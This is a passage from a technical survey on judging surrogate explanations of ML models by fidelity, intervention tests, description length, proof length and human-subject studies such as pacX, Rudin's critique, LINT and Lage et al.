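The loop can therefore run forever. This happens if the grammar cannot express the model's boundary closely enough. For example, if each test compares one feature with a constant and the boundary is a slanted line, each new formula adds steps to a staircase that never becomes the line. Even if a good formula exists, the solver may never reach it, because a grammar can permit infinitely many formulas.

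Neider and Ghosh prove that the loop ends in two cases. The first is when the grammar permits only finitely many formulas. Each counterexample rules out at least the current formula, so pacX eventually finds one that passes or runs out of candidates and reports that no explanation exists. That result shows only that no formula in the grammar is error-free, since one counterexample can eliminate a formula that is wrong on 1% of inputs. The second case is when a perfect formula exists and the solver always returns the first suitable formula in a fixed order, such as from short to long. If no earlier formula passes, the solver must reach the perfect one.

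In the experiments, pacX explained a decision tree that picks out fish from a table of animals with 16 features. It took 0.42 seconds to return `fins and not breathes`, which is what the tree computes. When Neider and Ghosh restricted the region to animals that do not breathe, pacX returned just `fins`.

The neural networks were harder to explain. Neider and Ghosh trained one on each of three public datasets and sought an explanation of its behavior near a single input, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and a time limit of 300 seconds.

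| Dataset | Conditions in the formula | Reported accuracy of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 7.3 | 0.85 |
| Zoo (animals) | 6.5 | 0.89 |

pacX ran out of time on all three, so none of these formulas carries the guarantee. The solver used at least 96% of the time, and testing used the rest. Neider and Ghosh had required formulas in a fixed form, a list of alternatives joined by `or`, each of them a chain of conditions joined by `and`. Without this requirement the solver was much faster, but the formulas were far longer, and on Adult and Iris they were also less accurate. The statistics in pacX are inexpensive, and its practical limit is the search for a formula.

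### Programs that agree for different reasons

Even perfect fidelity leaves open which features the model uses. Suppose a bank's model accepts everyone who earns at least 40,000 dollars and ignores everything else. In the bank's records, everyone in the north of the city earns more than that and everyone in the south earns less. Two programs then fit every record:

```
A: if income >= 40000: accept,      else: reject
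B: if postcode is in north: accept, else: reject
```

More queries from the same records cannot separate them, and pacX could certify either one. Only applicants who break the correlation can:

| Applicant | Model | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, earns 60,000 | accept | accept | accept |
| South, earns 25,000 | reject | reject | reject |
| North, earns 25,000 | reject | reject | accept |
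| South, earns 60,000 | accept | accept | reject |

In real data the correlation is rarely perfect, and the wrong program may then have the higher fidelity. If the postcode matches the income group for 97% of applicants, program B has a fidelity of 97%. A version of program A with its threshold at 45,000 uses the right feature, but its fidelity would be only 96% if 4% of applicants earn between 40,000 and 45,000.

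Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity even if it uses none of the features the model uses. Their proof uses two features that are always equal. The model tests whether the second feature is at least zero, and the explanation tests whether the first is.

They also built such a case from US bail records, with a model that used race and gender to label defendants as risky. They made three rule-based surrogates for it, with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one surrogate. Of the students who saw the model, 9% trusted it, compared with 88% of those who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender and mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Each group had only about ten students, but the gap is very large, and the fidelity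 scores did not indicate it.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses the term "external fidelity" for agreement between outputs and "internal fidelity" for agreement between decision processes. One way to assess internal fidelity is to compare how the model and the surrogate rank the features by importance. This would show that program B lacks internal fidelity, provided that the model's importance scores correctly separate the effects of income and postcode.

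### Intervention tests

An intervention test changes one thing and checks whether the explanation predicts the effect. To intervene on an input, the tester might raise a southern applicant's income from 25,000 to 60,000 and keep the postcode the same. Program A predicts that the model will switch to "accept", while program B predicts no change. Jha's halving algorithm for choosing examples works similarly and would arrive at income here.

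A test that makes small changes to the inputs needs a control, because most small changes don't affect the model's output. If 5 of 100 changes alter the output, a program that always predicts "no change" is right 95 times. The tester should therefore run at least one wrong program on the same changes, and count separately how many of the actual output changes each program predicts. The changed inputs can also be unrealistic. Testing a 12-year-old applicant with a salary of 90,000 shows how the model behaves, but that behavior may not matter to the bank.

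To test a program meant to describe one component of a network, the tester replaces the component with the program, as Hayes and colleagues did with attention heads. If the model's output stays almost the same, either the program reproduces what the component does or the component has little effect on the output. Deleting the component distinguishes these two cases. Replacing it with a wrong program is a weaker control, because that can disrupt the output more than deletion does.

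Deleting a component can mislead when a second component takes over its function. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with interventions on a network's internal features. One intervention often affects several behaviours at once, its effect can vary between similar inputs, and several different features can seem to control the same behaviour.

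Correlated features cause the same problem inside the network. In an example from the same paper, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "el doctor". One neuron controls this choice. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest a bias, or "male". Switching it off changes the translation in either case, so sentences about female doctors or male teachers are needed to tell which description is right.

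### Predicting what a model does on unfamiliar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built this ambiguity into an experiment. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

```
equal count: the string has as many ")" as "("
nested:      equal count, and reading from the left,
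             ")" never outnumbers "("
```

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind, so a program for either rule would have at least 99% fidelity to each model. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as `())(`, which have equal counts but are not nested. On these, 66 models always followed the equal-count rule, and 28 followed the nested rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 used only the first bracket, a rule that would have failed on the training data.

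Li and colleagues asked whether they could tell from a model's attention on ordinary strings which rule it would follow on the unfamiliar ones. They looked for "hierarchical heads", which divide the positions in a string into those where ")" outnumbers "(" and the rest, and give one group more attention at the end of the string. A head had to do this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both kinds of position. They predicted that a model with at least one such head would follow the nested rule.

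Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Only 68% of the models that behaved this way had such a head, so the method missed about a third of them. The 96% should also be compared with the accuracy of predicting "nested" for every model. Only 2% of the two-layer models leaned clearly towards equal counts, so that prediction was fairly safe for them even without looking at attention.

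Li and colleagues provide a better comparison by also predicting each model's rule from its training settings alone (depth, number of heads and weight decay, which keeps the weights small). Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random nested model above a random non-nested one, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Prediction from | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
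|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Examining the internals of models trained with familiar settings was unnecessary. Attention was useful only for new combinations of depth and weight decay, where general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did as well as the heads chosen for their meaning.

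Li and colleagues then made every attention head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A deletion test on ordinary inputs can therefore make a component seem unimportant when it matters on other inputs.

For one type of hierarchical head, the flattening made models follow the nested rule more often, even though models with such heads tend to follow it. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule while making the model less likely to follow it. But they see this reversal when they sort the heads by behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they sort them by behaviour on ordinary strings, which is what the predictions use, flattening tends to reduce nested behaviour for both main types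 of head.

In a second experiment, 79 larger transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The training data fitted two rules, "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main auxiliary verb". For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Whether a model had a head that attended to the main auxiliary predicted whether it followed the second rule, with a score of 0.76, but disabling such heads had almost no effect. Unlike most people explaining a single deployed model, the researchers in both experiments knew the competing rules in advance and had many similar models to compare.

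### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against using surrogates for important decisions, writing that "Explanations must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the model completely, people could use it instead of the model. A surrogate that matches 90% of the time misdescribes the model the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust the explanation or the model.

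Rudin adds that even a surrogate that closely matches a model can use the wrong features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal record, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

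One reply is that a known error is tolerable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares surrogates to simplified scientific models, which are useful though not exactly true, as long as their users state the limits and test them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts' explanations often do not match the process behind their judgments either, and argues that a surrogate can still help doctors predict how a model's output would change with its input.

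A bound like the one from pacX supports this reply because it limits how often the surrogate program is wrong. The bound does not identify the cases where the program is wrong, but users often can. Anyone who has the model's decision on an applicant can run the program on the same applicant and discard the explanation if the outputs differ. This check addresses the worry about the 10%, but it does not help with COMPAS, where the program may match the model's outputs for different reasons.

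Another reply is to explain a smaller region, where a surrogate can match the model exactly. With $d$ yes-or-no features, there are $2^d$ possible inputs, and *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that a decision tree with one leaf for each input matches the model perfectly. Such a tree has 8 leaves for three features but 1,024 for ten, so it soon becomes too large to read. A much shorter program may match the model just as well, and with ten features, 1,024 queries are enough to check it on every input. Checking every input also separates correlated features, because it includes combinations that are rare in the data.

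Rudin proposes using the readable program in place of the model. The program then describes the decisions exactly, because it makes them. It needs to be accurate rather than faithful to the old model, so it makes more sense to train it on real outcomes than on the old model's outputs. Rudin cites a three-rule model, based only on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

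An auditor who examines a vendor's model, or a defendant who challenges its score, cannot replace the model and has to explain it as it stands. Even an exact explanation of a model does not establish how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a model can predict outcomes well without working the way the world does. For example, a program that correctly reports an income threshold in a bank's model is not evidence that low income causes people to default.

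## Program length and complexity as measures of interpretability

A program can match a model on every test and still be too long for anyone to read, so researchers score programs for size as well as fidelity. They mostly use counts that a computer can calculate, because experiments with human readers are slow and expensive. Which program ranks as simpler often depends on the count used, and a program that scores well on every count can still be hard to follow.

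### What researchers count

These two programs predict whether a patient is at high risk:

```
Branching:  if Age >= 50: return Smoker
            else: return Diabetic

Formula:    return (Age >= 50 and Smoker) or (Age < 50 and Diabetic)
```

Both give the same output for every patient, so no fidelity test can tell them apart. Most of the usual counts can, but they favour different programs:

| Count | Branching program | Formula |
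|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2 | 1 |
| If-statements | 1 | 0 |
| Nesting depth of if-statements | 1 | 0 |
| Nodes in the expression tree | 6 | 11 |
| Levels in the expression tree | 3 | 4 |
| Distinct features | 3 | 3 |
| Bits, at 5 per node | 30 | 55 |

The six nodes of the branching program are `if`, `>=`, `Age`, `50`, `Smoker` and `Diabetic`. The formula needs 11 nodes because it tests the age twice. The last row assumes a language with 32 symbols, so picking one symbol takes 5 bits.

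The formula has fewer lines and if-statements, while the branching program has fewer nodes, tree levels and bits. The branching program would fit within the seven-node cap in the prototype by Singh and colleagues, but the formula would not. Line counts also depend on layout, since Python allows `Smoker if Age >= 50 else Diabetic` on a single line. The number of distinct features shows how much a reader has to know about a patient, but not how the program combines those facts.

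All these counts describe the whole program, but a person checking one prediction may need only a small part of it. The branching program takes two tests for any patient. The formula takes two for a smoker aged 50 or over and three for everyone else. The difference between reading the whole program and following one case grows with program size. For example, a balanced decision tree with 127 tests uses only seven for any one input.

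### Description length

Description length puts a program's size and its errors into the same unit. Imagine that one person has a model's yes-or-no outputs for 1,000 inputs and wants to send them to someone who already has the inputs. Sending the outputs one by one takes 1,000 bits. If a short program reproduces most of them, it is cheaper to send the program and then correct its errors. The message has three parts:

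1. The program itself.
2. The number of errors, $k$. This is a number from 0 to 1,000, which takes about 10 bits.
3. The positions of the errors. There are $\binom{1000}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ positions, so naming one choice takes $\log_2\binom{1000}{k}$ bits.

The receiver runs the program and flips its output at each of those positions. The table compares three programs. The last column shows the comparison when the number of inputs rises to 10,000, assuming each program's error rate stays the same.

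| Program | Errors in 1,000 | Bits for positions | Total for 1,000 inputs | Total for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 50 | 282 | 332 | 2,911 |
| 200 bits | 5 | 43 | 253 | 663 |
| 400 bits | 0 | 0 | 410 | 413 |

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give the general form of this sum:

$$L(\mathcal{D}) = L(M) + L(\mathcal{D} \mid M)$$

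Here $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the data, $M$ for the explanation and $L$ for a length in bits. The minimum description length principle is to choose the explanation with the smallest total length.

For 1,000 inputs, the 200-bit program has the smallest total of program length and correction bits. It is 160 bits longer than the shortest program but needs 239 fewer bits of corrections. The exact program uses another 200 bits to remove the last five errors, which take only 43 bits to correct. Like fidelity scores, these totals need a baseline. If the model outputs "yes" for 100 of the 1,000 inputs, a 5-bit program that always outputs "no" has a total of about 470 bits, only about 70 more than the exact program.

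The principle favors patterns that recur across many inputs and excludes branches that handle only one or two exceptions. At 5 bits per node, starting a program with `if Age >= 50 then yes else` adds five nodes, or 25 bits. When five errors remain, this branch must remove at least four of them to save more bits than it adds, because removing three saves only 24 bits. Mimic programs keep branches that handle one or two exceptions, so they grow with the sample.

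The choice also depends on the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the exact program has the smallest total, because the corrections get longer as the sample grows and the program does not. Two auditors who query the same model 1,000 and 10,000 times could therefore choose different programs. The sample size affects the trade-off between program length and accuracy, as the weight $\lambda$ does in the objectives for surrogates, but nobody sets it with that trade-off in mind.

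Gauderis and colleagues avoid this by fixing the fidelity that the user requires and then looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it, instead of adding the two terms. In the example, requiring 95% agreement selects the 40-bit program, requiring 99% selects the 200-bit program, and requiring 100% selects the exact one, whatever the sample size.

Neither version measures understanding. Both treat all errors alike, so five errors on patients over 80 cost as much as five scattered ones. Both also ignore the work of running the program. This one counts the steps that a number takes to reach 1:

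```
steps = 0
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
    steps = steps + 1
```

The Collatz program halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. The program is short and every line is clear, but a reader can hardly predict its output without running it. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, and starting from 27 takes 111. Description length can even penalise things that help readers. For example, renaming `Smoker` to `x2` shortens a program's text but makes it harder to understand.

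### The shortest possible program

The length of a particular program may only show that its author missed a shorter one. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, removes the author from the definition. The complexity of an object $x$, such as a list of a model's outputs, is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

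Here $U$ is a programming language, $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U(p)$ is what $p$ prints.

No algorithm can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, a program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would need perhaps a few thousand bits, most of them for the algorithm that computes $K$. This is a contradiction, because no program under a million bits can print a string of that complexity.

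The length of any program that prints $x$ is an upper limit on the complexity of $x$. Proving that no shorter program exists is hard, because some shorter candidates may run forever and there is no general way to tell which. The small grammars that researchers give to solvers have no loops, so every program stops, and a solver with enough time can rule out all the shorter ones. The result is then the shortest program in that grammar, which may be much longer than the shortest program in another.

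A theorem limits how much the language matters. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The proof is to write an interpreter for $V$ in $U$ and put it in front of the shortest program in $V$. The constant is the length of that interpreter, which does not depend on $x$. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives a similar bound in the other direction.

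An interpreter of 10,000 bits makes no practical difference for an object that needs a billion bits, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about explanations short enough to read. The 200-bit program in the example has the shortest total by only 79 bits, so the theorem does not rule out a different program having the shortest total in another language. Someone could even add a symbol that stands for the whole exact program. At 5 bits per symbol, that program's total for 1,000 inputs would fall from 410 bits to about 15. Comparing lengths is therefore informative only if the language was fixed before anyone saw the programs.

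### Length hidden in library calls

Adding a symbol for a whole program sounds like cheating, but programmers do something similar whenever they call a library. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, prints two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In compact Python they look like this, next to a call to Python's own library:

```
Subtraction:  while y != 0:
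                  while x >= y:
                      x = x - y
                  x, y = y, x

Remainder:    while y != 0:
                  x, y = y, x % y

Library:      math.gcd(x, y)
```

The program shrinks from four lines to two and then to one, although the computer may do the same work each time. Seiller points out that a machine can compute the remainder `x % y` by repeated subtraction or in some other way. The remainder version doesn't specify the method, so it is a weaker claim about what happens inside a model than the subtraction version.

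Short function names can still help readers who know what the function does. Most programmers understand `math.gcd` faster than loops that compute the greatest common divisor. But the attention programs of Hayes and colleagues may call spaCy, whose parsers are trained neural networks, so a three-line program can depend on a second model that nobody has explained.

One remedy is to write out every operation before measuring anything. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) did this for policies, the rules an agent uses to choose its action in each situation. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on control tasks and video games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests use weighted sums of features) and small neural networks.

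Kohler and colleagues then "unfolded" the policies they measured into plain Python. In one example, the policy for a car that has to climb a hill is a single library call, `policy.predict(s)`. Unfolded, it computes three weighted sums, one of which is `0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1] + 0.575`, and takes the action with the largest sum. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

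Each policy was scored on its size in bytes and the time it took to choose one action. Size is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, and time for the effort of working through one decision. The distinction comes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who argued that both are part of simulatability.

Decision trees did better than neural networks on simple control tasks when measured by time. When measured by size, neural networks could do better than trees with a similar number of parameters, because a tree's text includes all the branches that a given decision skips. No type of policy was best on every task. A neural network had the best balance of simplicity and performance in a lunar landing task, while a tree had the best balance in the video game Pong.

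Kohler and colleagues regard their measures as valid partly because the results match earlier work. But the two measures disagree, and earlier work supports each. User studies had found trees easier than models built from equations, while Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree, so almost any result would have matched one or the other. Processor time is also only a rough guide to human effort, since multiplying by 30.830 is about as easy as comparing two numbers for a processor but harder for a person. Loops cause a further difficulty because the number of repetitions can depend on the situation, so the unfolded program can change in size from one step to the next. None of the policies in the experiments had loops.

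### Three meanings of "simple"

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) tries to define what such counts should measure. It proposes an "explanatory virtues framework" for choosing between explanations of a neural network, in response to a case in which two research teams had explained the same model with contradictory mechanisms. The framework's criteria come from the philosophy of science and include accuracy on known data, success on new data, the ability to explain several phenomena together, and simplicity.

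Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide simplicity into three measures:

- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is its description length in bits, given what the reader already knows.
- Complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that parsimony and conciseness can rank explanations differently. They give the example of sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppose one explanation uses ten features from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses eight from a dictionary of a million. The second is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features. But naming a feature takes about 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one, so the first is more concise, at about 100 bits against 160. They report that replacing the feature count with description length solved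 several problems with sparse autoencoders, including a tendency to split one feature into many.

They also want explanations to be "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation $E$ meets this condition if no small edit increases

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ is a measure of complexity. If $k$ is a length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. A branch that costs 25 bits and corrects one error lowers the score, and so counts as an arbitrary patch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the idea in terms of success on new data, but the formula uses only the data to which the explanation was fitted. An explanation can therefore satisfy it and still fail on new inputs.

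The framework gives researchers a common list of things to compare. It doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for more simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure of simplicity an open question.

### Compositional description length

Gauderis and colleagues offer a definition that separates the cost of a model's structure from the cost of explaining it to a person. They treat a model as a diagram of connected parts. Its compositional description length, in simplified notation, is

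$$L = \underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_f L(f)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{int}}}_{\text{interpretation}}$$

The sum counts each distinct part $f$ once, so reusing a part adds only wiring. $L_{\text{int}}$ is the description length needed to translate what the parts do into terms people understand.

Breaking up a part can lower the total. Suppose a part turns 20 yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. A table of its outputs needs $2^{20}$ bits, or about a million. If the part applies two separate tests, each to ten of the inputs, and combines the results with `and`, two tables of 1,024 bits each and a little wiring describe it completely. Breaking up parts too far raises the total, because the wiring becomes the hardest thing to follow.

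A new decomposition counts as an improvement if it saves more bits on representation than it adds to interpretation. For example, if it saves 500 bits on the parts and wiring but the new parts take 700 more bits to explain, the total increases by 200 bits and the decomposition is worse.

A computer can measure the representation term, but the interpretation term depends on the reader, and Gauderis and colleagues have no general way to measure it. They suggest a code that gives short descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks structures in the same order as their difficulty for people, compressing the model always improves the total. A measure of interpretability has to establish whether any code does so. Gauderis and colleagues write, "A concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret." They also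 note that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is why the program with 111 steps looks simple.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces. Training encourages the model to need only a few pieces for any one input, so a short list of pieces can describe what the model uses on that input.

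In addition to short lists, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the model still work when they remove any combination of the unused pieces. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every training input that only reproduces the model's output on that input. Each list would then have a single entry, but the pieces together would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. The trained pieces only partly meet the requirement. An automated search for harmful removals changed the model's predictions moderately after 20 steps and drastically after 320.

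Even if the requirement held fully, the lists would describe the weights rather than the computation. A few simple pieces can interact in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call the length of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for the length of the computation, and know of no principled measure of computational simplicity to replace it.

### The length of a proof

Another approach is to measure how much an explanation shortens a proof about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. For each model, Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that its accuracy was at least some number $b$.

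The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the model works. The model's attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A shorter proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and can derive a limit for the rest.

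| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Use the separate roles of attention and copying | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Use more of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column estimates how much of the model's behaviour each proof leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. The first step in the table cuts the number of operations by a factor of four million and loses less than five percentage points. The next step cuts it by only a factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

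The proven accuracy falls because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it doesn't explain. Small irregularities in several parts of the model rarely all push in the same harmful direction, but the proof has to allow for it. Some proofs with about $2^{21}$ operations guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%. A proof's length is therefore informative only together with the accuracy it proves.

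This measure is harder to cheat than the length of a program. The count includes every operation, so a library call cannot hide work, and a false account of the mechanism does not lead to a good guarantee. But two million arithmetic operations are too many for a person to read, so a compact proof is evidence that the researchers' account is accurate and economical, not that other people can follow it. The models are also tiny, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who consider compact proofs promising, note that nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger ones.

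### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replace the human reader with a language model. Their LINT score rests on the idea that a program is interpretable if a description in everyday language is enough to rebuild it:

1. A language model receives the program and describes it in plain words. It may mention numbers but must not go line by line or use programming jargon.
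2. Another copy of the language model checks the description for jargon. If it finds any, the program gets a new description.
3. A further copy, which sees only the description and the rules of the programming language, writes five programs from it.
4. The score is the highest similarity between the behaviour of the original and any of the five.

Kohler and colleagues describe LINT as a measure of a language model's perplexity, but the score depends only on how the rebuilt programs behave.

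Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They first tested ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials, along with programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for unreadable code. The ordinary programs all scored 1 and the contest winners all scored 0. In the pair the paper shows, the readable program has 13 lines and the unreadable one has four, so a line count would wrongly rate the unreadable one as more interpretable. The test is easy, though, because the tasks are so common that GPT-4 could write a working program from a description such as "sorts a list".

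The second test used 20 programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time. A different program picked at random from the 20 matched the original's action 73% of the time, because many actions in the game are routine. Against a fixed set of opponents, the rebuilt programs had the same result as the originals in 84% of matches. When GPT-4 wrote five programs without seeing any description, the best of them did so in 42%, so the descriptions carried information.

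Bashir and colleagues then made the programs less readable by adding lines that have no effect on play. With 10 extra lines, agreement on actions fell to 87%, and with 23 it fell to 73%, no better than for a random program from the set. For ten programs written by people, agreement fell less, from 98% to 85%, with up to 71 extra lines. LINT ranked the programs as expected, but a line count would have too, because every change made the programs longer. Only the contest entries show that LINT can detect something that a line count can't.

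The score also depends on the language model. A newer model might rebuild programs that GPT-4 could not, so scores from different models are not comparable. A language model may succeed with a strategy that a beginner at the game would not understand, or fail with a specialised programming language that its users know well. Bashir and colleagues advise against training a system to maximise LINT, because it could learn to put the code in its descriptions instead of writing clearer programs.

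## Testing whether people understand the explanation

Node counts, description lengths and scores from a language model are indirect measures of whether people understand an explanation. To test understanding directly, researchers give people an explanation and a task, and measure how well they do the task. The choice of task matters, because an explanation can help people with one task and hinder them on another.

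### Four tasks

Suppose a hospital's model behaves exactly like this program, which returns true for patients at high risk:

```
if Age >= 50: return Smoker
else: return Diabetic
```

An experimenter could ask four kinds of question about it:

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What does the model output for a 62-year-old diabetic who doesn't smoke? | low risk |
| Verification | Does "high risk" fit the program for a 45-year-old diabetic who doesn't smoke? | yes |
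| Counterfactual | Would the output for the 45-year-old change at the age of 50? | yes, to low risk |
| Error detection | Should a doctor accept "low risk" for the 62-year-old? | no, if diabetes still matters at 62 |

A person can pass the simulation task by running the program line by line, without understanding what it does as a whole. Verification questions have only two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right. Answering a counterfactual question usually means running the program twice, and such questions are close to what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. Error detection differs from the other tasks because the answer is not in the program. The reader has to know something about patients, and the program helps only if it leads the reader to notice that the model does not use diabetes for patients aged 50 or over.

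### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used the first three tasks to find out which kinds of complexity give readers the most difficulty. They hand-wrote rule sets about the meals or medicines that suit various aliens, so that no participant could rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or when the alien is calm. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stop for long during the test, so the results describe people who could already use such rules.

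The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time needed for a correct answer.

| Change to the rule set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Defining the concepts separately instead of writing them out inside the rules | +7.9 s | +13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

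A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Concepts had statistically significant effects in both versions, but repetition did not have a significant effect in either. The paper's text reports that the two measures of length had significant effects only for meals, but its table shows much stronger evidence for medicines.

Going from one concept to five slowed readers by more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten slowed them by about 9. Part of this gap may come from the study's design, because readers needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply.

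Defining a repeated part once and reusing it improves an explanation's score on description length, but it made readers slower in this study. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions told people to put accuracy before speed, so they apparently took longer instead of making more mistakes. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they got more of the counterfactual ones wrong.

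Layout matters too. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared ways of presenting a classifier to people in a credit-scoring setting. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid. For the hospital program it would look like this, with a dash where a condition doesn't matter:

| Age 50 or over | Smoker | Diabetic | High risk |
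|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | – | yes |
| yes | no | – | no |
| no | – | yes | yes |
| no | – | no | no |

According to a summary in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), people using decision tables were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident in their answers, and voted the tables easiest to use. A table can grow quickly as conditions are added, so this result may not hold for large models.

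### A clear model and its mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, registering their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two models made the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

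In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. One of the five groups worked without a model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. On ordinary apartments, staying closer to the model would have improved people's estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

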